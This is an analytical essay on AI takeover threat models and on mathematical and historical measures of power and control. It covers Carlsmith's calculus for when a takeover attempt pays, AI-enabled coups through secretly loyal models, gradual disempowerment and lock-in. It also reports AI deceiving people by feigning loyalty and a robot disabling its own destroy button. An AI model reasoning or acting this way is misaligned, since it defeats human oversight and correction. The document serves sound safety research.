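The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a large gain in power. Bostrom's argument relies on the fact that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but nothing close to human power. Members of the reading group raised a related doubt, that humans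 may owe their position to storing and passing on knowledge rather than to general intelligence. People living 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little of their power.

This weakens the analogy with human evolution more than the conclusion, since AI systems can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can teach it. But it suggests that the system would need the accumulated tools of a civilisation, many of which other people control. The group discussed a trading program that wins trillions of dollars on the stock market. One member thought this would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that countries would close their stock markets before tolerating a single trader that dominant.

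### When takeover is not easy

In a later analysis of AI power-seeking, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for this model relies heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by a very wide variety of methods. He begins with what would make an attempt rational for an AI system. The system would have to make plans, consider takeover among them, act on its plans and stick to them. It would also have to care about outcomes over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful to it.

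He expects developers to build systems with most of these features on purpose, because a good assistant needs them. The case for a long time horizon is less clear. A company might want an AI system to care about next year's profits, but that doesn't give the company a reason to make the system care about the whole future of the universe.

Even a system with all these features might prefer to cooperate. Carlsmith's breakdown of its incentives can be simplified into a sum. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, T the value to the system of having taken over, F the value of having tried and failed, C how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. An attempt makes sense when

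pT + (1 − p)F − C > B

Suppose T is 100, F is −50, C is 10 and B is 70. With a 99% chance of success, the left-hand side is 88.5, which is more than B, so the system attempts a takeover. At 80% it is 60, which is less than B, so the system does not. The chance of success has to be above about 87% for the system to make an attempt. If people offered the system a peaceful arrangement worth 90, it would have no reason to attempt a takeover even if success were certain.

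The classic premise removes most of this calculation, because when success is nearly certain, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. Training a system to avoid particular acts may also not help when many routes are open, because the system can look for a route that doesn't involve those acts. For example, a system with a strict rule against lying might mislead people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of a lie. But if there are only a few routes, and all of them involve breaking into data centres or deceiving people, fairly crude training against those acts might be enough.

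Defenders of the classic argument can reply that extremely powerful systems will arrive eventually, and that the premise will be true of them. Carlsmith accepts that this may be true, but thinks the weaker systems that come first still matter, because people could use them to make later systems safer. He is also more hopeful about stopping any single AI system from gaining a decisive advantage than about stopping several systems with different values from gaining one together.

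Human societies give some evidence that conflicting values alone do not lead to conquest. Most people live alongside much stronger companies and governments that do not share all their values, and violent attempts to take everything are fairly rare. Bales's point about the losses from using force and the gains from trade would help explain this. His point would also apply to an AI system only slightly stronger than its rivals, but not to the system in Bostrom's last phase.

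### A coup without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators have always depended on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. A president who orders troops to surround parliament needs them to obey, but some may refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

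What each of these people does also depends on what they expect the others to do. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when the rest of the army stayed out. Plotters often won by making success look inevitable, so that opponents gave up. Even attempted coups are rare in established democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, which deters officers who might otherwise join a coup.

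Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need to persuade anyone. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading AI company might be able to run up to ten billion copies of an AI worker, if the software used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. Robots would have to be much better than they were in 2025 to replace soldiers and mechanics.

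One advantage a would-be ruler might start with is AI systems that are openly loyal to them. For example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone having decided which comes first. In some situations, the robots would follow an illegal order. This could happen without a plot, because it is hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis when courts and ministers disagree about what the law is.

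The head of an AI company could also have each generation of AI systems train the next to serve him in secret, until their descendants were running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Detection may also improve. The danger is greatest if auditors have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to the model and its training data.

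A few people might instead have abilities that nobody else has, in areas such as weapons research, political strategy or hacking. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI companies, and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Within a company, automating AI research would replace the human researchers who now need access to the best models. In the extreme case, one person would have the advice of millions of AI experts while everyone else used models from the year before.

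A person takes control when the forces that obey them are strong enough to stop anyone else from intervening. Those forces might already belong to the state, or a company with automated factories might build its own. A head of state could also take control more slowly by using better strategists to keep winning elections, replacing officials who might refuse orders, and using legal powers that earlier governments lacked the staff to exercise. Few people would then still be able to object when the head of state dissolved the legislature.

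In this model, a coup still requires some human cooperation, but much of it comes earlier. The ruler may need nobody on the day of the coup, but in the years before, engineers have to build the systems, officials have to buy them, and judges may have to allow it. They don't have to know what they are helping with. Many of the safeguards that Forethought recommends would therefore put more people back into the process. For example, it recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that an army buy its systems from several suppliers.

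Outsiders would probably notice an openly loyal workforce, and a president who demanded one would face hostile newspapers and resignations. Today outsiders would also notice a private army, because building one takes many people and a long time, but AI might let someone build one quickly and in secret. A hidden loyalty might show no sign until someone used it.

After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him. If his country led the world in AI, he might then dominate other countries. But he might be wrong to think he was in charge, since AI systems that only pretended to be loyal could help him win and then take power themselves.

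Past coups support the claim that plotters need soldiers, but no ruler has yet done without them. The strongest predictions, including one of a ruler who needs nobody, depend on machines that can do almost everything, including repair one another. Until such machines exist, a strike by power station technicians could still bring down the ruler.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or rebellion. People can steer society explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A firm that needs staff has to pay them, and a government that needs taxes and recruits has to keep its population healthy enough to supply both. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing people's work more cheaply.

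In the economy, people would first lose their wages. As automated firms came to hold more of the money, production would shift toward what they buy, such as chips and electricity. People could become richer in absolute terms while their share of economic power shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

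Culture has so far depended on people to make it, choose it and pass it on. Beliefs that stopped people from working or feeding their children tended to die out with those people. If AI systems wrote most of the books and songs, and kept most people company, a culture could spread even if it harmed the people in it.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Political scientists speak of a "resource curse" in countries where the government relies on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens, and Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. Ministers might still make decisions in name while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and carried them out.

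Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a country gets nine-tenths of its revenue from a few AI firms. Its unemployed citizens want higher benefits, but they cannot strike, and the government fears that the firms will move abroad. The firms fund most of the programmes people watch, and these present human management as slow and a little selfish. At the next election, the parties compete to remove the remaining limits on automation. People would normally use the state to restrain firms and public opinion to restrain the state, but here the firms, the state and public opinion all favour more automation.

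This scenario doesn't require anyone to want power, and it may end with no identifiable ruler. It depends on nearly everyone cooperating in small ways, as when a hospital buys a cheaper scheduling system.

### Would people still own everything?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper does not show how all of humanity would lose out. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems did earn wages, they could be copied so cheaply that competition might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their pay. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among humans, with a small group owning almost everything.

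In the comments under the notes, Kulveit and colleagues questioned how secure that ownership would be. They argued that property rights exist because a state enforces them. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, so people who live entirely on investments depend more on the state's goodwill. They also observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. The answer was that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the winners would be the humans allowed to invest. That seems right, and it supports the prediction of inequality more than the prediction that everyone loses.

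They also replied that income can belong to someone in name only. British officials have collected customs duties for the king since about the thirteenth century. At first, kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money, but now the king can do neither. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. If AI systems followed the same path, the process would look much more like an ordinary takeover. Another factor was that most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats came to believe what they read.

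According to the notes, people with money would still decide what sells in culture. Kulveit and colleagues answered that culture shapes what people want. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan already influence political debate in the United States, though their owners have almost no economic power. However, people who wanted to keep human control might not need to match the other side's budget. If they could make their case with 1% of AI-generated material as entertainingly as the other side did with 99%, audiences could still choose their material.

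In the notes, the author is most sceptical that the few dozen leaders who run the most powerful governments and AI companies would lose power. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, so it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. The author guesses that all humans are ten times less likely to be disempowered while AI systems do what their developers want than the world is to see extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

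Kulveit and colleagues replied that this picture gets large organisations wrong, because the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. They expect an institution's AI systems to serve the institution too. Leaders might also accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Once some accepted, others would have to follow to keep up.

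Part of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could still happen, while the notes express much less worry. The notes also express doubt that systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. If they were good enough to help with alignment research, millions of them would soon improve one another, and if they were bad enough to sabotage it, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

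He also questions whether a handover would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an aligned AI system might govern better and give people more effective control over their situation than they have now. Keeping power from it could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues asked whom the system would be aligned to. Officials would only rubber-stamp its decisions if it served the American state as an institution, and the republic would become a dictatorship if it served the president personally. This is a good reason to doubt that competing governments would build a system that served everybody, but it doesn't show that such a system would govern badly.

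Another reason for calm in the notes is that a gradual process leaves time to understand it and respond. This is reassuring only if voters and governments would still want to respond after years of the cultural change the paper describes. The author tried to write the most persuasive version of the story, with about 20 competing AI companies and several rival blocs. He found it more convincing than he had expected but still thought change on such a scale was unlikely.

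### When it is too late to intervene

In all three models, the outcome could be settled before anyone could identify a new ruler. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. AI systems might not openly give people orders until years later.

He gives three examples. In one, a laboratory has a superhuman AI system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon release their own. There is no time to convince the competitors of the danger, so the outcome is fixed even if the conquest takes years. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that no government can slow their development. In the last, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal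 that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously.

No AI system governs anybody in these examples, and in the persuasion example there may not yet be one that could. The point of no return would also be hard to date. Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun. Some critics see no reason to expect a single point. They think people lose a little influence with each decision, such as founding another AI company, so any date would depend on how much loss one chose as the threshold.

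Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed defining an AI system as takeover-capable once nothing that known human institutions could plausibly do within a few months would be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Either the system could take over by itself, or a group of people could use it to take over almost at once and then resist any attempt to stop them. An AI system running without permission on a company's own computers would not meet the definition if governments could still defeat it by imposing better security.

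Someone challenged this definition by imagining a world in which only China could build powerful AI. Stopping China from eventually building it might be nearly impossible, since China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. China's future AI might then seem to meet the definition before it existed. Greenblatt replied that he would count a delay as a success. He wants to identify the stage at which even aggressive action by many parties might come too late.

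After that stage, publicly exposing the takeover attempt would be much less useful, so an AI system or a plotter has a strong reason to stay hidden until then. A government that waited for a company director's first illegal command would respond five years late if the country's military robots had been secretly loyal to him for that long.

### How control could last

Human regimes are hard to preserve because leaders die, their heirs have other ideas, and officials stop believing in the cause. Rival states also put pressure on them, though a singleton would escape this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a regime escape many of these pressures and last for an extremely long time. This is called lock-in, which means that a feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time.

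*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The paper first argues that a founder's values reach the next generation of humans only through upbringing and texts, which people reinterpret. If an AI system held those values, a regime could store it as digital data, keep many copies, and correct any copy that had changed. Centuries later, officials who disagreed about what the founder wanted could consult the original system.

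The regime would also need loyal staff to carry out those values. AI workers would not age, and the regime could check them against the stored version. Finally, it would need protection from outsiders. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the three authors think it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

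*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime might choose or shape the preferences of future generations, which would prevent one source of opposition from arising. AI could also enforce agreements that nobody can cancel, even if all the parties come to regret them. For example, two states might divide up space and be unable to change the terms a century later, even though both found them foolish.

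The argument depends on people knowing how to make AI systems keep the goals they are given. If a dictator could not do this, his AI workforce might turn on him. An AI system that had seized power would have the same problem with its successors, though it might be better at solving it. Storing values exactly, for example in a constitution, also does not determine how they apply to situations the founders never imagined, such as something invented ten thousand years later. Asking a stored copy of the founder helps only if its answer still makes sense in that world.

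Competition is another difficulty, because two or more independent powers would each have to adapt to keep up with the others, and a regime that refused to change might lose. Control could therefore be durable in this extreme sense only if it were exclusive or if the rivals made a binding agreement.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* treats lock-in as plausible but counts it among the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the very long-term future. It calls the blog's earlier treatment of lock-in hand-wavy and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. The blog Overcoming Bias also criticised that treatment. *AGI and Lock-in* has since gone a long way towards providing such a report, but it is still an argument about what would be technically possible, and no institution has lasted even 10,000 years.

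A regime's founders might not want its goals to be permanent. They could build a very stable regime with a procedure for amending its goals, and for the first century it might look the same as one without such a procedure. An observer in the tenth year could find out whether the regime had rivals and who could retrain its AI staff. If ordinary citizens could still vote to retrain the AI staff, the regime's goals would not yet be locked in.

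## Mathematical measures of power and control

Citizens' power to retrain a regime's AI staff by voting depends on how much difference their votes would make. Mathematicians and computer scientists have formulas for measuring this kind of power. Voting indices measure how often a voter can change a result, and empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could influence later events. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Each formula captures only part of what complete control means.

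### Voting power

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 25 and 25 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 but which is now named after John Banzhaf, starts with a list of every winning coalition. A member is critical if the coalition would lose without them.

Banzhaf index of a voter = times that voter is critical ÷ times any voter is critical

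A and B can win together, and both are critical. The same goes for A and C. When all three vote in favour, only A is critical, because A can win with either of the others. A accounts for three of the five times a voter is critical, so A has 3/5 of the power, while B and C have 1/5 each.

The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, is based on a model in which voters join a coalition one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the coalition's total up to the quota.

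Shapley–Shubik index of a voter = orders in which that voter is pivotal ÷ all possible orders

Three voters can join in six orders. When A comes first, the next voter is pivotal. A is pivotal in the other four orders, where A comes second or third, so A's index is 4/6.

If A buys one vote from C, A can pass any motion alone and nobody else is critical or pivotal. Both indices then give A all the power, although A's holding has grown by only one percentage point. Shareholders with very different holdings can also have equal power. With holdings of 49, 49 and 2, any two shareholders can win, so each has a third of the power, including the one with 2% of the votes.

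A share of resources is therefore not a share of control. AI systems' share of a country's wealth could rise for years without changing who makes any decision, and then a small further rise could change who makes all of them. The effect depends on the rules that turn wealth into decisions, which are harder to trace when companies own one another. In the example, 50 votes give A a veto but not rule, because A can block every motion but cannot pass one alone. Exclusivity would require everyone else's index to be zero.

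The indices fail as measures of takeover because they count only formal votes. An AI system that drafted every motion and advised every shareholder would score zero, and so would a general with troops outside the meeting. The indices also ignore alliances. If B and C always vote together, the company has two blocs of 50, neither of which can pass a motion alone, and A's Banzhaf index falls from 3/5 to 1/2. Thousands of small shareholders who let copies of one AI model vote for them might form such a bloc without knowing it.

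### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that needs no voting rules:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and p(a) is how often the agent chooses each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, or how much an observer who learned the action would find out about the later state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is the value of I(A; S′) when the agent varies its actions in the way that carries the most information. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), the result describes how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it does. This suits power over people, which can also exist without being used.

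For example, an official has a lever that opens or closes a sluice gate. If the lever always works, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the gate does the opposite of what she chose in a fraction e of cases, she has

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. An error rate of 11% leaves about 0.5 bit, so a lever that works 89% of the time carries only half as much information as a perfect one. At 50% the gate's position has nothing to do with the lever, and her empowerment is zero. At 100% it is back to 1 bit, because she could learn to pull the lever the other way.

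According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent with perfect control over which of N distinguishable states occurs has log₂ N bits of control. The maximum therefore rises with the number of states, and reliable control over eight outcomes equals 3 bits. This measure resembles requisite variety, which also depends on how many different responses a controller has.

If human empowerment were zero, no combination of votes, strikes and sabotage would make any later state more or less likely. This matches exclusivity closely, since people who could veto, resist or remove a controller would have some effect on what happened next. But zero empowerment over everything would also mean that people could not choose what to eat. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future that an agent wants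 to control. A sensor could also restrict the measure to who commands the army and who makes the laws, although the paper does not apply it to politics. People might then have zero empowerment over their government even if they had many bits of empowerment over their daily lives.

The measure would also have to cover people jointly. If a million people each vote in a referendum by tossing a coin, one voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result, but together the voters decide it completely. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Treating a population as one agent assumes that its members can coordinate, which secret police exist largely to prevent. A score of zero also does not identify who is in control, since people can lose control without anyone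 else gaining it.

### Influence over things nobody wants

The main weakness of empowerment is that it counts any influence, however useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which, for three steps, a robot can offer a person either a board of seven switches that do nothing the person cares about or help with any of the person's four possible goals.

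With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but can't reach any of the four goals. The robot's help makes all four reachable but gives the person only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore offer the board instead of its help. Similarly, a regime could raise its citizens' empowerment score by letting them choose the colour of every lamp post.

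Measures can give different results even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and compared empowerment in each one with "goal revelation", which is how much an observer can learn from the outcomes about what the person was trying to do. The same state ranked best on both measures in only 57.8% of environments.

Goal revelation can also fail to detect a loss of control. For example, an interface might have two buttons, each of which delivers what the user wants 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, a user who keeps pressing the labelled button never gets what they want, but an observer learns exactly as much about their wishes as before.

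Another difficulty is choosing whose empowerment to raise. Some kinds of power are zero-sum, so empowering one person can disempower others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan their work. They tested the idea in simulated grids where an assistant moved boxes to increase a user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27–96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate of disempowerment depended strongly on the assistant's objective.

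### Average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, R, which gives every state a number. V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect starting from state s, where each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Then

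POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1). Additional options therefore add little once an agent has many. POWER is 0.99 with 99 options and just under 1 with a million.

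Turner and colleagues also use a symmetry argument to prove that, in many environments, seeking POWER is the better choice for most goals. Suppose that going right leads to a copy of everything available on the left, plus something extra. For any goal that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a goal that makes right better. So among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many make right better as make left better, which is the sense of "most" in the theorems.

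In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid the ghost, even if its reward does not depend on the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can avoid being switched off.

Turner and colleagues point out that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. The theorems cover agents that follow the best possible plan in a finite world they can observe completely, and trained systems rarely follow such a plan or observe their world completely. A count of reward functions is also weak evidence of which ones developers will choose, since developers do not choose at random. The theorems do not show when an agent that seeks POWER will take power from others.

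Even an ideal agent doesn't always go to the state where it would have the most POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to one with 2/3. The first action is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

POWER overstates what real agents can do because it assumes they act optimally. A person could win next week's lottery by choosing the right numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win it. The same problem would arise if humanity were treated as a single agent. A population might be able to overthrow its rulers tomorrow if everyone made the right move at the right moment, even though nobody expects this to happen. Turner and colleagues consider a version for imperfect agents in an appendix.

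A state's POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the average included only the goal of being switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER.

### Adding up human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates V, the probability that the person would attain it, allowing for mistakes, limited information and what other people will probably do. The system does not need to know which goal the person really has. The person's power is then

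W = log₂(sum over goals of V^ζ)

where they recommend ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring gives more weight to reliability. Two certain options are worth 1 bit, but four options that each succeed half the time add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is worth 0 bits.

In a later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this from axioms and combine everyone's power in one formula:

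P = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

In the formula, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them loses that bit and the other rises to 10 bits, P falls to about −0.001, and no further gain for the second person can bring it back to 0. Their average power, however, rises from 1 bit to 5. The formula should therefore register a coup that might not show up in an average.

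The protection weakens as the population grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains by k other people who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains by only one other person. If two others each rose from 1 bit to 3, P would rise despite the loss. Protecting someone against gains by eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. Each extra person also lowers P, even if they are as powerful as everyone else, so a fair comparison between two dates must include the same people.

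The tests so far are small. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. Neither tests the measure on a real or simulated court, company or parliament. Heitzig and Potham call tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings "crucially needed".

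Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a measure closer to practical use, based on records of how people interact with a deployed system. It compares how often people get what they were pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose a benefits office handles four kinds of request, and people get what they asked for 90% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Under the formula, outcomes then reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits needed to identify a request.

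The guarantee would still be about 0.4 bit if the office always gave people something other than what they asked for, because consistent refusal also carries information. The comparison of 90% with 25% is therefore better evidence that people are getting what they want. The office would also need to know what each applicant wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on its own score, since this would corrupt the measurement.

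### The comfortable dependant

People can score highly on all these measures even if they have what they want only because an AI system provides it. In a hypothetical town of 100 residents with one vote each, an AI system gives each resident any one of 16 services on request, but without it they could manage only two. The council can vote to replace the system, but the system runs the town's machines and could ignore the vote. No source works through this case, but the formulas give the following figures for each resident.

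| Measure | While the system helps | If it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Empowerment over services | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, with random rewards | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | 4 bits | 1 bit |

The Banzhaf index doesn't change, and the AI system's index is zero throughout. The other measures reflect the loss only after it has happened. An observer could learn more by calculating each score twice in advance, first assuming that the system will keep helping and then that it will stop. The 3-bit difference is the part of a resident's power that depends on the system's cooperation.

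Dependence also affects what a system that maximises human power would do. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which a robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It leaves the pause button working unless people seem too likely to use either button or its help adds too much to their power. People who rely on it heavily are therefore the least likely to keep a way of stopping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even against human power, so that it has a reason to reduce people's dependence.

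### What a calculation for a society would need

Researchers can calculate a voting index for a shareholders' meeting because it has few enough voters and clear enough rules. None of these works calculates any of the other measures for a whole society. One obstacle is size, since a country described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm for calculating empowerment as too slow for use on a working robot, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers have to approximate empowerment in complex environments.

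Measured power also depends on the time horizon. A voting index measures power in a single vote under current rules, but a majority could use that vote to abolish the next one. Empowerment is calculated over a fixed number of steps, and Turner and colleagues show a case in which the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this problem, but its discount factor still determines how much the distant future counts.

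Calculating human influence over several time horizons would help. People might still be able to close any factory this month, even though nothing they do now could change who governs in 20 years. Their empowerment over government would be high for the short horizon and zero for the long one. This would define Kokotajlo's point of no return mathematically as the date when the long-horizon figure reaches or nears zero.

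Finally, apart from the voting indices, every measure needs a model that predicts what would happen if people acted differently. Such a model would be hard to build even for an ordinary government, because most of the strikes and rebellions it would have to predict have never happened. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking". Bostrom's treacherous turn would make this problem worse, because a model based on an AI system's record of obedience would show people firmly in control until the system refused an order.

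## Measuring control of territory, populations and institutions

Nobody can yet calculate empowerment or POWER for a whole country, but armies, courts and political scientists have often had to judge who controls one. They rely on observable signs, such as whether officials dare to sleep in a village or who occupies the president's office a week after a coup. They did not design these measures for AI, and each measure captures only some of the five dimensions.

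| Measure | What it looks at | Dimensions it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlet grades | Security and public services in each hamlet | Scope, with some depth and exclusivity |
| Zones of control | Which side can operate in a place | Scope and exclusivity |
| Law of occupation | Whose authority applies in a territory | Scope and exclusivity |
| Effective and overall control | How closely a state directs an armed group | Depth |
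| Coup datasets | Who holds power after a week | Exclusivity at the top, and a week of durability |
| Force ratios | Enforcers per 1,000 people | Independence, indirectly |

### Grading every hamlet in South Vietnam

In January 1967 the United States began grading every hamlet in South Vietnam, where the government it supported was fighting communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), the American officer advising each district filled in a monthly form for every hamlet there, covering 35 topics, including guerrilla attacks, taxes, schools and drinking water. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon for processing by computer. Grades ran from A, for a completely pacified hamlet, to E, with a separate label, VC, for hamlets the Viet Cong held.

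The overall grade combined security with development. If the two counted equally, a hamlet with top marks for security and bottom marks for development would get a C. So would a hamlet that guerrillas attacked every week but that had a good school and clinic. In the first, the government has no rivals but does little for residents. In the second, it provides services but has armed rivals. The average therefore doesn't distinguish exclusivity from depth.

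On 30 January 1968 the communists launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on towns and cities across South Vietnam. According to The Press' *Control Of 1.1m Civilians Lost* (1968), American officials listed 67.3% of the country's 17.2 million people as living in relatively secure areas in early January, and 61% by April. The share under communist control rose only from 16.3% to 18.3%, because most of the 1.1 million people the government lost control of now lived in contested areas.

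The government's control looks much weaker when measured by hamlets instead of people. In the April figures, it held 61% of the population but only 36% of the hamlets. Of these, 4,559 were relatively secure, 4,093 were under the Viet Cong and 4,084 were contested. The government held all the main towns, and the Viet Cong were most active where few people lived. The CIA's *Pacification in the Wake of the Tet Offensive in South Vietnam* (1968) reported a severe setback in most of the 44 provinces, with many of the gains since 1965 apparently wiped out in some areas. The national figure fell by only six percentage points, which does not reflect the severity of that setback. Measuring scope therefore requires at least two numbers, one for people and one for territory.

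### How good were the grades?

Pool and colleagues tested the system in the second half of 1967. They questioned advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon also interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. The researchers graded 106 hamlets from the answers and compared the results with the advisers' grades.

The advisers' security grades had a correlation of 0.53 with grades based on the hamlet chiefs' answers, and the same correlation with the researchers' own grades (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). For development, the correlations were 0.30 with the chiefs' grades and 0.14 with the researchers'. Agreement between the advisers and ordinary villagers was hardly better than chance. Their overall grades were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, compared with 67% expected by chance.

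Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to trends in security. That seems fair, though they could test only whether observers agreed, not whether any of them was right. The villagers' grades were also noisy, since they usually came from five to seven interviews per hamlet. But a government would have learned little from the overall grades about whether its people felt secure and well served.

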